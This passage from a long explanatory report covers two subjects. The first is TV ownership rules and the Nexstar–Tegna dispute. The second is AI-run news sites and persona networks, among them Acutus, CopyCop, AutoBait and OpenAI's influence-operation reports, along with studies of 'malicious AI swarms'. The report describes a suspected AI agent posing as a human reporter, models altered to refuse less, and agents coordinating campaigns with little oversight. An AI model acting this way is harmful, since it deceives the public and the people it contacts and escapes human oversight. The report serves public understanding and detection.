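For decades, American law has limited common ownership of television stations, mostly through numerical limits. In 2004 Congress directed the FCC to prohibit any company from owning stations that together reach more than 39% of US households with televisions. Another rule restricted companies from owning more than one of the four most-watched stations in a market, until a federal appeals court struck it down in 2025 (TV Tech, *U.S. Appeals Court Vacates FCC’s Top-Four Station Ownership Rule*).

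Nexstar agreed to buy Tegna in August 2025 for about $6.2 billion. The combined company would have 265 stations and reach 80% of households. *Nexstar says preliminary US injunction goes too far, should be reversed* (Eichelberger and Brown, 2026) gives its reach as 54.5%. The lower figure is based on the FCC's discount for UHF stations, which counts only half the households in their markets because UHF signals were once harder to receive. Both figures are well above the 39% limit, but the FCC gave Nexstar waivers, and the company completed the purchase on 19 March 2026, within hours of approval.

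The satellite broadcaster DirecTV and eight state attorneys general had already sued. On 17 April Judge Troy Nunley ordered Nexstar to keep Tegna separate until a trial. Tegna must have its own managers, and Nexstar may not influence its newsrooms, programming or staffing, according to *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Preventing Nexstar-TEGNA Merger Integration* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. So Nexstar owns Tegna's stations but, if it obeys the order, does not control what they broadcast.

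That separation has been hard to maintain. Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies* reports that three Nexstar officials joined Tegna's board and that the judge rebuked the companies for not disclosing the appointments. *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments* (Bastidas, 2026) reports that Nunley ruled on 6 August that the appointments had violated the injunction. If a federal court struggles to keep an owner out of its subsidiary's business, viewers have little chance of telling whether a common owner is interfering in its newsrooms.

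The case is mostly about money. The court defined the market as licences to carry stations affiliated with the four big networks, and it worried mainly that Nexstar could charge cable and satellite companies more. In 16 of the 31 areas where both Nexstar and TEGNA had stations, the merged company would have more than half the market. The court also found that the merger would probably make local news worse, citing academic studies and Nexstar's record of combining newsrooms. Nexstar's appeal reached a hearing on 17 November, by which time 13 states were suing (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). The trial should begin in July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

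On 6 August 2026, the day of the ruling about Tegna's board, the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the national cap and judge each deal separately. The FCC argued that streaming services reach over 80% of American adults with no such limit, and that broadcasters need scale to compete with them (FCC, 2026). Commissioner Anna Gomez, who voted against the repeal, argued that Congress had set the cap and only Congress could change it (Gomez, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*). The FCC says Congress never took away the agency's power to alter ownership limits.

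Doubts about the repeal cross party lines. Axios' *FCC ownership cap vote faces legal challenges* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz is "skeptical" that the cap can change without an act of Congress. The lawyer Andrew Jay Schwartzman said the FCC was more likely than not to lose, depending on which court heard the case. In late November, a coalition of unions and nonprofits asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to suspend the repeal while it considers their challenge (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Cable and pay-television groups filed similar challenges in Washington (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

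Gomez also objected that case-by-case review gives the government "the power to reward broadcasters who play ball". If so, stations with different owners could become less independent of each other, because every owner hoping for a merger would have reason to avoid offending the same officials. The FCC says it will decide each deal by whether it serves the public interest.

Even a strict cap would do little about concealment, because it limits how many households one company's stations can reach, whether or not viewers know who owns them. A company could stay well below the cap and still hide its ownership from every viewer. Websites need no broadcasting licence, so Metric Media could have added another thousand without reaching any limit.

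National reach is also a poor measure of how many independent sources a person has. The economist Andrea Prat has pointed out that three outlets can each have a third of the audience whether everyone divides their time among all three or each person follows only one. A cap treats these cases the same, even though people can check one outlet against another in the first, while in the second each owner has a third of the public to itself.

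Counting owners also requires knowing who they are, and a station's licence may not show who runs it. For years, a company run by the political commentator Armstrong Williams held the licences for several stations that Sinclair operated under a shared services agreement. In August 2026 Williams moved to transfer the stations to Sinclair outright, and the FCC has approved the first transfer, according to *FCC OKs Sale of Stirk Property Tied To Sinclair Quartet Pluck* (Jacobson, 2026). The sale will increase the number of stations Sinclair formally owns, though it was already running them. A rule that counts only licences would miss such arrangements, and disclosure rules should make them public.

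## How does one operator run many news sites with AI?

Metric Media filled its sites with templates and press releases because original articles cost money. A language model removes most of that cost, so an operator can give every site its own articles. Investigators have published the most detail about The Wire by Acutus, an American site that ran 94 full-length articles between 29 December 2025 and late April 2026, apparently without reporters. Acutus was only one site, but the same software could have supplied many sites.

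In April 2026, someone using the name Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, to ask for comment on an Acutus story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already included the article's full title, and Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no sign that Chen existed, but found parts of Acutus's editorial system in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser.

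### From topic to publication

To create an Acutus article, someone filled in a form with a topic, background for the AI to use, and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". The "Generate Story Draft" button then produced the article, and "Regenerate" produced another version. Other tools extracted quotations from research notes and checked grammar.

Software then checked facts, quotations, sources and compliance with the Associated Press's style rules, and ran a fifth check labelled only "acutus". It flagged problems and proposed corrections, which a person presumably accepted or rejected. Acutus left the timestamped records of these reviews open to anyone. In the median article, 44 seconds passed between the first correction and the last, and publication followed ten seconds later. The software's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 articles was "needs_revision", but the operator published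 them anyway.

An editor may have spent more than the 44 seconds on an article, because the clock starts at the first correction and the editor could have read the draft carefully before then. The 42 articles that apparently failed the review make such careful reading hard to believe, unless the software recorded the review result before the corrections and never updated it.

Johnston also ran the articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 69% of them as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human work. Such programs make mistakes, but the code supports the result. Some review records keep a passage's earlier wording under the label "aiOriginalText", which suggests that AI wrote it.

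Many of the quotations seem to have come from other websites, but at least one came from someone who thought he was dealing with journalists. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, "a production of a number of independent journalists". Michael Chen also emailed PauseAI, a campaign group that Acutus criticised. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* dates the email to February and gives its subject as "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

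Johnston concludes that Chen was an AI agent, a program that can send emails and conduct interviews by itself. The code refers to a "reporter agent" that submits interviews for review, and written answers would suit a program. But a person using a chatbot and a made-up name could have left much the same evidence. The evidence that Chen was not a real reporter is therefore stronger than the evidence that no human took part in the emails.

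Metric Media's templates could not be used to interview anyone. A fresh quotation from a Harvard professor makes an article look properly reported, and Fuller shared the resulting article. The emails could also do harm. Acutus reported that, for an article about John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on the dangers of AI, it had asked the clients of his video firm whether they intended to keep working with the firm. Sherman could have lost business over those messages even if nobody had opened the article.

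Acutus offered its stories free to other publishers, as a kind of wire service, and its settings invited AI companies' software to collect them. The operator may have cared less about direct readers than about newspapers and chatbots that might repeat the articles.

### Who ran Acutus?

The evidence weakens at each step from the site towards OpenAI. The code is strong evidence that Acutus used AI, but it doesn't show who runs the site.

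Johnston suspects Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Johnston found only four posts on X linking to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, the firm's president, had written or shared two of them. Hynes lives in New Hampshire, and Acutus wrote about New Hampshire and neighbouring Maine surprisingly often. In January, Acutus attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen in American drug pricing, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. The drug makers' trade group PhRMA, a Novus client, had lobbied for that reform. Acutus's internal log for the article lists "PhRMA statements" as a source, although the article quotes nobody from PhRMA. Another article quoted Hynes, as a representative of Novus, praising a housing policy in terms that suited another Novus client, a home builders' association.

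This makes some connection with Novus likely, but it doesn't show that Novus ran the site. A separate company could have run Acutus and sold coverage to several PR firms, much as Brian Timpone's companies took money from different campaigns. That would also explain why one small site covered cryptocurrency, franchising and Senate races.

Novus is in turn linked to Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), through the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* separately describes close ties between the firm and the AI industry's campaign. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of the super PAC's main funders.

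All these relationships are real, but nobody has published evidence that money or instructions for Acutus passed through them. Only about 15% of its articles concerned AI, so an AI campaign was probably not its only purpose, but those articles repeated Leading the Future's arguments. A PR firm might have written them on the super PAC's orders, or simply to please a client that shared those views.

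Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising". OpenAI did not answer Landymore's questions before publication. In June it said in a general statement that it does not direct the super PAC Leading the Future or have any view into its operations, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, support the group in a personal capacity. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*, the couple gave the group $25 million in 2025, and OpenAI says it has never donated to a super PAC.

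Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that by August both OpenAI and Leading the Future had distanced themselves from Acutus, and that the site had published nothing new since Johnston's article. Neither Johnston nor Plagiarism Today includes a reply from Novus or Hynes.

### CopyCop's spare sites

CopyCop, a covert Russian influence network, works on a much larger scale. The security company Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the network had added more than 120 sites, with AI-generated branding and fake journalists. The company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted over 300 more in the first nine months of 2025. Recorded Future attributes the network to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from the GRU, Russia's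 military intelligence agency. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have also linked Dougan to the GRU.

On a single day in January 2025, CopyCop registered 35 sites for American readers. By September, only six had carried one of the network's own false stories or come up on social media. The other 29 published AI rewrites of ordinary news. These articles build up a genuine archive on each site, and the operators can choose one of the sites when they have a false story to plant. One Nation instead made its Alaska Navigator site look older by putting a false date on an article.

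Even the figure of 300 overstates the number of distinct publications, because Recorded Future's list of French addresses includes more than thirty "mirrors", duplicates of other sites in the network. Mirrors help keep the content online if somebody takes the original down.

CopyCop seems to run its own AI models instead of using a commercial chatbot. They are most likely versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets people download, which other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. Dougan had complained at a Moscow meeting that Western models were biased against Russian news. An operator that runs models on its own server also has no account that an AI company could monitor or close. Recorded Future named two particular versions, but this was partly guesswork based on their popularity and on a date in some stray text that roughly matched the end of their training data.

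That stray text came from model errors. An article on one supposedly American site included the model's acknowledgment of a request to rewrite the text. An "exclusive" in Silver City News about a planned Russian attack ended with a note that the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals also makes it worse at following instructions. But Llama 3 dates from 2024, and operators can now download much better models, so such errors may become rarer.

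The network has also used one of its sites as a source for another. In June 2025 a site posing as Armenia's Green party accused the French nuclear company Orano of plotting to bury waste in an Armenian national park. The article cited "French media reports" and linked to a piece published two days earlier by Courrier France 24, another CopyCop site. A reader who followed the link would have found apparent confirmation from another country.

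### Sites that sell advertising

Most operators of AI news sites seem to be after advertising money. DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisements appear, found more than 200 sites that belonged to a single group, in an operation it called AutoBait. The operators had left their instructions to the AI in the sites' code, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*. They told it to put the most shocking points first and to make pictures that looked like casual phone snapshots. Many of the articles made no sense, but the group didn't need visitors to return after they had seen the advertisements.

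Each article page cost less than $2.25 to generate. If a thousand page views brought in $10 of advertising revenue (an illustrative figure), a page would cover its cost within 225 views.

AutoBait's separate site names were more useful against advertisers than readers, because a company that blocked one bad site might keep paying for the other 199. The scheme did not depend on readers noticing that several sites agreed. This is still hidden common ownership, though it has little direct effect on what the public believes.

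*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media bought specialist sites that readers already knew, on subjects such as space travel and business, then published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month on them. Former insiders said the company had fired a large share of its writers. The sites replaced them with invented authors who had fraudulent credentials.

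The company did not hide all its purchases, and in 2025 it announced that it had bought the marketing publication DMNews. But a reader who saw articles from Space Daily and Silicon Canals side by side would have had little reason to suspect that they shared an owner. Google News sometimes put both at the very top of its personalised page. In a follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report that the network often published many slight variations on one story. A reader could easily have mistaken these for several newsrooms reaching the same conclusion.

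### PR firms and invented newsrooms

National Today has been a website about holidays since at least 2017. Around January 2026 it also began publishing news, in sections with names like Sacramento Today and Cleveland Today. The site belongs to TOP Agency, a public relations firm. Harrison Dupré, in *A Prominent PR Firm Is Running a Fake News Site*, tried to count one day's articles and lost track at around 300. Many were rewrites of other outlets' reporting, with no credit or link. These rewrites sometimes replaced real people's names with "Jane Doe".

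TOP tells prospective clients that National Today can help them reach ten million consumers. It isn't clear what a client would gain from appearing beside such articles, and TOP did not answer Futurism's questions. TOP did not hide its role very well, since its own site advertises National Today and its chief executive, Benjamin Kaplan, has a byline there. The local section names were probably more misleading than the ownership, because they made one national site look like dozens of city newspapers.

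The South Florida Standard, part of a group of 17 sites, went further by inventing its staff. Its editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, was fictitious, with an AI-generated portrait and a biography, also written by AI, that described her as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (Payne, 2026) found that her colleagues were also fictitious. Some had social media accounts from early 2026 with no posts. The site published three stories a day, including on weekends, by running real outlets' articles through AI. Its administrators said they had not intended to plagiarise.

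Articles published under a real writer's byline can still be copied from other outlets. Nota closed its network of local news sites in April 2026 after the journalism institute Poynter found more than 70 examples of copied material. The company had told Axios that its editorial staff wrote and fact-checked every story. But one of its writers told Poynter that he had put local outlets' articles through Nota's AI tools and published the results under his own name, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026). The copying involved at least 29 outlets, and each copied article could look like a second report of a story that only one newsroom had investigated.

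### The French count

The largest published count of AI news sites comes from Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French site Next. He had found about 75 by May 2024, 1,000 by February 2025 and more than 15,000 in French alone by July 2026. Manach estimates that fewer than 300 publishers launched more than 75% of them, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). Most of these publishers are individuals or tiny companies that specialise in getting pages to rank well on Google.

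Manach checks how many articles each author on a site publishes and at what hours, whether the author exists, and which company appears in the site's legal notice. He also looks for other sites with the same registered owner or advertising account. He treats chatbot-like formatting as only one clue among several. He does not use AI detectors, because he thinks they too often mistake human writing for AI writing and miss text that AI did write.

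This is a sensible way to judge one site, but it has limits as a way to count them all. Shared advertising accounts lead from one site in a large network to the rest, so the method probably finds large networks more easily than lone sites, which would exaggerate how concentrated the business is. Part of the growth since 2024 must also come from Manach and his helpers getting better at searching. Jordaan gives no error rate for the classification.

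The 300 publishers also differ greatly in size. They run three quarters of the 15,000 sites, an average of about 37 each, but Manach says that roughly a hundred of them manage more than 20 sites and that some networks exceed 10,000. If the count includes all the sites in one network of that size, that network accounts for about two thirds of the total. Many of its pages may have very few human readers and exist mainly to raise other sites' search rankings by linking to them.

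NewsGuard counts 3,749 sites in 16 languages, less than a third of Manach's French total. The two counts must therefore differ in the kinds of site they cover or in how thorough they are. NewsGuard's count has grown quickly from 277 in June 2023, as Plagiarism Today notes.

Most of the sites in Manach's count and in AutoBait exist to make money from advertising. Manach's 300 publishers are therefore evidence of widespread common ownership, but not of 300 people trying to change French politics. False stories written only for clicks can still do damage. Jordaan reports that one publisher used AI to produce thousands of articles a day, including false claims that supermarkets were selling carcinogenic meat, and reached more people than the main French media companies.

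### What became cheaper

AutoBait's $2.25 a page is about a tenth of the $22 that a freelance writer earned for the Maine Business Daily's attack on Sara Gideon. The two prices aren't for equivalent work, because the freelancer wrote a specific story for a client and AutoBait's pages were often gibberish. Acutus is a better example of what AI can do. It published dozens of long articles on complicated policies, apparently with very little editing.

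News sites invented staff before AI, and Journatic was using false bylines by 2012. AI has made invented staff more convincing because an operator can now give every name a portrait and a plausible life story. If Johnston is right about Michael Chen, a fake reporter can also answer emails.

Variety among the sites has improved less than one might expect. National Today repeatedly inserted the same apparently fabricated quotation about property damage in San Francisco into unrelated articles, including one about the Dallas Cowboys. Several CopyCop sites kept the default design of the same web template, including its placeholder masthead, "The World Times". These operators could have made their sites more varied for little extra money, but didn't make the effort.

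However, the known cases probably make AI networks look clumsier than they are, because of a large selection effect. Acutus came to light through a suspicious email. AutoBait's operators left their instructions to the AI in public code, and CopyCop's articles still contained stray replies from the model. A network that avoided such mistakes would be less likely to appear in these investigations.

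### Where the readers come from

A site whose articles cost little to produce still needs people to see them, and the number who do varies enormously. For comparison, the table also includes Stop News and RuntimeWire. Stop News was an AI-assisted influence operation that OpenAI reported in 2024. RuntimeWire, which Gizmodo profiled, is openly AI-run and has a named owner.

| Operation | Audience | Who counted |
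|---|---|---|
| Acutus | 4 linking posts on X in under four months | Johnston |
| Stop News | 2,100 followers on Facebook and Instagram | Meta |
| RuntimeWire | 118,000 reads in a month | The site itself |
| Brown Brothers Media | 50 million page views a month | The company itself |
| 250 French AI sites | 23 million visitors in April 2026 | Médiamétrie, a ratings company |

The figures measure different things, and operators have reason to exaggerate their own. But the French figure comes from a ratings company and is too large to dismiss. Manach puts the French audience at almost 40% of the public, while roughly 4% of American adults visited a pink slime site around the 2020 election. The previous December, the French sites' monthly audience was 15 to 16 million, and three quarters of visitors were 50 or over.

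Google accounted for much of the difference. The French figure covers the 250 AI sites recommended most often by Google's Discover service, which suggests articles to phone users. By Manach's count, almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most often in the summer of 2025 were AI-generated. Two publishers earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site on Discover. Manach thinks the recommendation system wrongly counted the time that annoyed readers spent examining an article as a sign that they liked it.

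A site that gets most of its readers through Google can lose them quickly. Most of National Today's results disappeared from Google Search and Google News after Harrison Dupré asked the company about them. Brown Brothers Media, whose traffic also seemed to come mostly from Google, stopped publishing within two weeks of the first Futurism investigation.

Political operators also reach readers in other ways. One Nation bought advertisements on Meta's platforms. CopyCop relies on pro-Russian influencers, and few of its sites have social media accounts. According to Recorded Future, its stories regularly spread across several platforms and have sometimes entered mainstream political debate. The influencers seem to matter more to this success than the number of sites, since 29 of the 35 American sites had yet to play any part in it.

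Reputation is also hard to generate with AI, so operators have tended to take it from others. Brown Brothers Media bought known titles, and AutoBait's group took over lapsed web addresses, including one with ties to a financial blogger who had died. Stop News gained few followers on social media, but its supposed British news brands appear to have formed "information partnerships" with a church in Yorkshire and a school in Wales. Seeing the church's name beside one of those brands would have given a parishioner a better reason to trust it than anything on the site.

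## How does one operator speak through many personas?

An operator can create the appearance of many sources by inventing people, without running a publication. In the best-studied case, which predates chatbots, staff of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation with close links to the Russian government, posed as ordinary Americans on social media during the 2016 American election campaign. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, measured how often the IRA's posts reached real users. They surveyed 1,496 Americans on Twitter during the campaign and collected the posts in each person's timeline.

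One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. One per cent of this sample is only about 15 people, so another sample could easily give a different figure, but exposure was clearly concentrated in a small group. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent had no Russian posts in their timeline. The average was about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, most of whom presumably meant to vote for Donald Trump anyway, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats and independents did.

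Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian content on Twitter and changes in people's policy views, polarisation or voting. This finding doesn't rule out small effects, or effects on other platforms. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years.

Just 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in respondents' timelines. Most exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts that respondents followed, and retweets' share of exposures reached 75–80% by election day. The IRA therefore owed its reach to a few successful personas and to the real people who shared their posts. When a friend shared an invented American's post, the friend's judgement gave readers another reason to trust it.

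### What would make personas a swarm?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, accept these findings but think they reflect the limits of human staff, who are expensive and slow to try out new messages. They also note that the IRA wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust as well as win votes. AI could remove the staffing limits, they argue, through what they call a malicious AI swarm. This is a set of AI-controlled agents that:

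1. keeps persistent identities and memory
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses
4. operates with minimal human oversight
5. can work across several platforms.

A traditional botnet is a network of automated accounts that follow a script. Five hundred of them might repost the same slogan at noon. In a swarm, one agent could spend months discussing school meals on a parents' forum before mentioning a candidate, while another could try a joke about the same candidate elsewhere and drop it if nobody laughed.

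So far, operators who use AI have mostly asked a chatbot for a batch of comments and posted them from many accounts. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes users, probably linked to Iran, who wrote prompts in Persian and received short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted these comments on X. The model wrote the text, but people appear to have run the accounts.

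The five-part definition is hard to apply from outside because posts don't show how much a human supervised them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that researchers could test more easily. Its core features are multiple agents, persistent roles or identities, coordination, adaptation and a collective division of tasks. Minimal oversight and the use of several platforms are no longer core features. The paper distinguishes swarms from AI-assisted writing and from centrally managed networks of personas, and treats swarms that revise their own goals as speculative.

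That 2026 paper reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It predicts that mixed operations will come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement while AI supplies volume, translation and variety. A swarm's personas would still be one source because they share an operator, but they would be cheaper to maintain and harder to recognise as a group.

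### Comment accounts from China

Much of the public evidence about AI personas comes from OpenAI, which can examine how operators used ChatGPT before it banned them. It rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message spread but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Category 1 means activity on one platform with no sign of spreading, while Category 3 means activity on several platforms with some pickup by real audiences. Higher categories involve established media and public figures.

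OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI thinks its operators worked on a social media team at a private technology company with provincial government clients. The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and clerks, and messaged a YouTuber to ask for a former Chinese police officer to speak about the failures of American policy. To the YouTuber, the requests would have seemed to come from a varied audience.

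The operators used ChatGPT to help write work reports, one of which explained how to run personas on Facebook. Each persona was supposed to have a believable daily life, and the accounts were supposed to interact with one another while appearing organic. The operators also planned to keep backup accounts and test topics and formats on different audiences. Employees were to carry out this plan, although parts of it resemble a swarm. The operators were still using ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for worksheets, but they had also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions.

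The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", requested comments in bulk and made political cartoons about American trade policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in Category 1.

OpenAI had a stake in the subject because it needs data centres and some related accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It acknowledged that the public was already concerned about energy prices. A few invented complaints about electricity bills are no reason to think other people's complaints are invented.

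### An institute with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, sometimes credited to the wrong author. One article on migration came from a real think tank, but the institute attributed it to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

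Operators in Russia used ChatGPT for posts promoting the articles on five platforms, though it hadn't written the articles themselves. Some posts appeared under the institute's name and others came from accounts that looked like ordinary users. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at different countries, and some of those channels shared the institute's posts. Someone who came across the institute, an apparently unconnected admirer and an "American" news channel could have taken them for three independent sources.

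Typical posts received few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### Seven bylines in real publications

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two operations that reached further. In one, which it calls "Bogus Bylines", users in Iran invented seven Western writers and offered articles under their names to real publications. The users had ChatGPT polish long drafts about the US–Iran conflict, fit them to each outlet's submission rules and write the emails to editors.

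OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or republished from July 2025 to October 2026. News reports differ on how many outlets ran them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives roughly a dozen. *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the Washington Post's reporting, gives at least 20.

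One outlet, Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 of the articles under four of the names. A regular reader might have thought that four commentators had separately reached similar views about the war.

A column by one of the seven, "Ervin Hoskins", also appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people. The paper received it from PeaceVoice, a small liberal organisation in Oregon. PeaceVoice had been sending the paper articles for years, so the publisher, David Adlerstein, felt no need to check who Hoskins was. He liked the column because it was thoughtful and avoided harsh attacks on President Trump, which would have annoyed his mostly conservative readers.

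The same operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. The operators had the same AI tools for both, so the difference is good evidence that reach depended on where the text appeared. The comparison is imperfect because long articles and one-line comments serve different purposes.

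OpenAI could not identify the operators and thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire. The activity's Iranian origin therefore doesn't establish that the Iranian government ordered it.

### A research centre whose staff didn't know

The other October case, "Dark Clark", targeted Latin America from Russia. The operators apparently used a fake persona named Mia Clark to control a Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. They recruited local researchers, who seem to have worked in good faith, unaware of the Russian connection. Much of what the centre published was their own research, according to Antoniuk. The operators had used one invented manager to get real people to speak for the centre, and interviewing those people would have revealed nothing false about their identities.

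The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they said they had used a fake email address to pose as an education authority in Lima and tell schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. A far-right member of the European Parliament then responded to a Polish news report about it.

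That response led OpenAI to rate the operation Category 5, the first operation it had placed at that level. Some of the successes the operators reported to their superiors were not their work, so their account of how the school event came about is somewhat doubtful. If it is true, they needed only one fake official and an email for their most successful message.

| Activity | Response | Breakout category |
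|---|---|---|
| Two China-linked groups | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Iranian comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Iranian articles | Almost 100 articles; one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
| Russian operation in Latin America | Press coverage in two countries and a politician's response | 5 |

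The follower counts measure only how many people could have seen something. Nobody has published how many people read the Iranian articles or believed them.

OpenAI says that in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years, operators also gained more reach through real media outlets than through fake accounts. But this sample includes only operations that used ChatGPT and were caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that operators were increasingly using several AI models, so one company may see only part of their work. Operators that run their own models, as CopyCop seems to, would not appear in OpenAI's records at all. A swarm's operator would have good reasons to run its own models too.

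Several of the swarm's features appear in documented cases, where operators have kept personas going for more than a year, worked on several platforms and used AI to vary their messages. The published reports don't show agents that adapt in real time with little human supervision. The technical components for such agents exist, but operators' use of them is still a projection.

### Simulated campaigns

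*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can coordinate a campaign on a small artificial social network. Ten agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Another 40, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users, played the public, half leaning towards the campaign's views and half against them. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, share and follow.

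The researchers compared three arrangements and ran each three times. In the simplest, the ten campaign agents knew their goal but not who else shared it. In the second, they also knew their teammates' names. In the most organised, they met privately every five rounds to review results and suggest tactics, and a separate agent turned the most common suggestions into a plan.

Better-organised agents supported each other more, and the hashtag spread sooner and for longer. Just telling the agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as the regular meetings. An operator might therefore need to give very few instructions after setting up the personas, although in this experiment people still chose the goal and the team.

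The coordinated agents' posts also grew more similar in meaning, and the agents shared the same material more often. This fits poorly with the idea that a swarm hides by varying its content, since investigators look for that kind of similarity when they search for coordinated accounts. Agents instructed to avoid detection might behave differently.

*IO Factory*, by Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), used a much larger simulation to study effects on an audience. It shares several authors with the original swarm paper. The main experiments had 10,000 simulated civilians. The researchers ran each experiment 13 times with 1,000 operators guided by an AI manager and 13 times without them, then compared how far the civilians' views moved on a scale from 0 to 10.

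The campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.13 points and support for eating insects by 0.13, compared with the runs without operators. In a separate experiment it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. These are small shifts for a campaign with one operator for every ten civilians, but the size of the shifts depends on a rule that the researchers wrote:

change in view = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

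Here p is how persuasive an AI judge considers the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is a weight for that civilian. r is the discount for seeing the same post again, λ is the general rate at which views change, d is the direction of the message, and γ is the judge's confidence. Suppose p is 0.5, τ is 0.4, λ is 0.1, γ is 0.8, and u, r and d are 1. One post then moves the civilian by 0.016 points. If the researchers had set λ at 0.2, the same post would have moved the civilian twice as far.

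The discount also applies only to repeated views of the same post. If ten personas reword one claim, each version counts as new, which amounts to assuming that civilians don't notice the common origin. Whether real people notice is one of the main questions about persona networks.

Olejnik and colleagues state that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. Simulations can show that agents can divide up work and what traces doing so leaves. Researchers can also use simulations to change one assumption at a time, or to practise detecting a campaign without deceiving anyone. But simulations can't show how many real people would see the posts, care about them or vote differently, because the simulated public is made of language models and rules.

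### Text, distribution and trust

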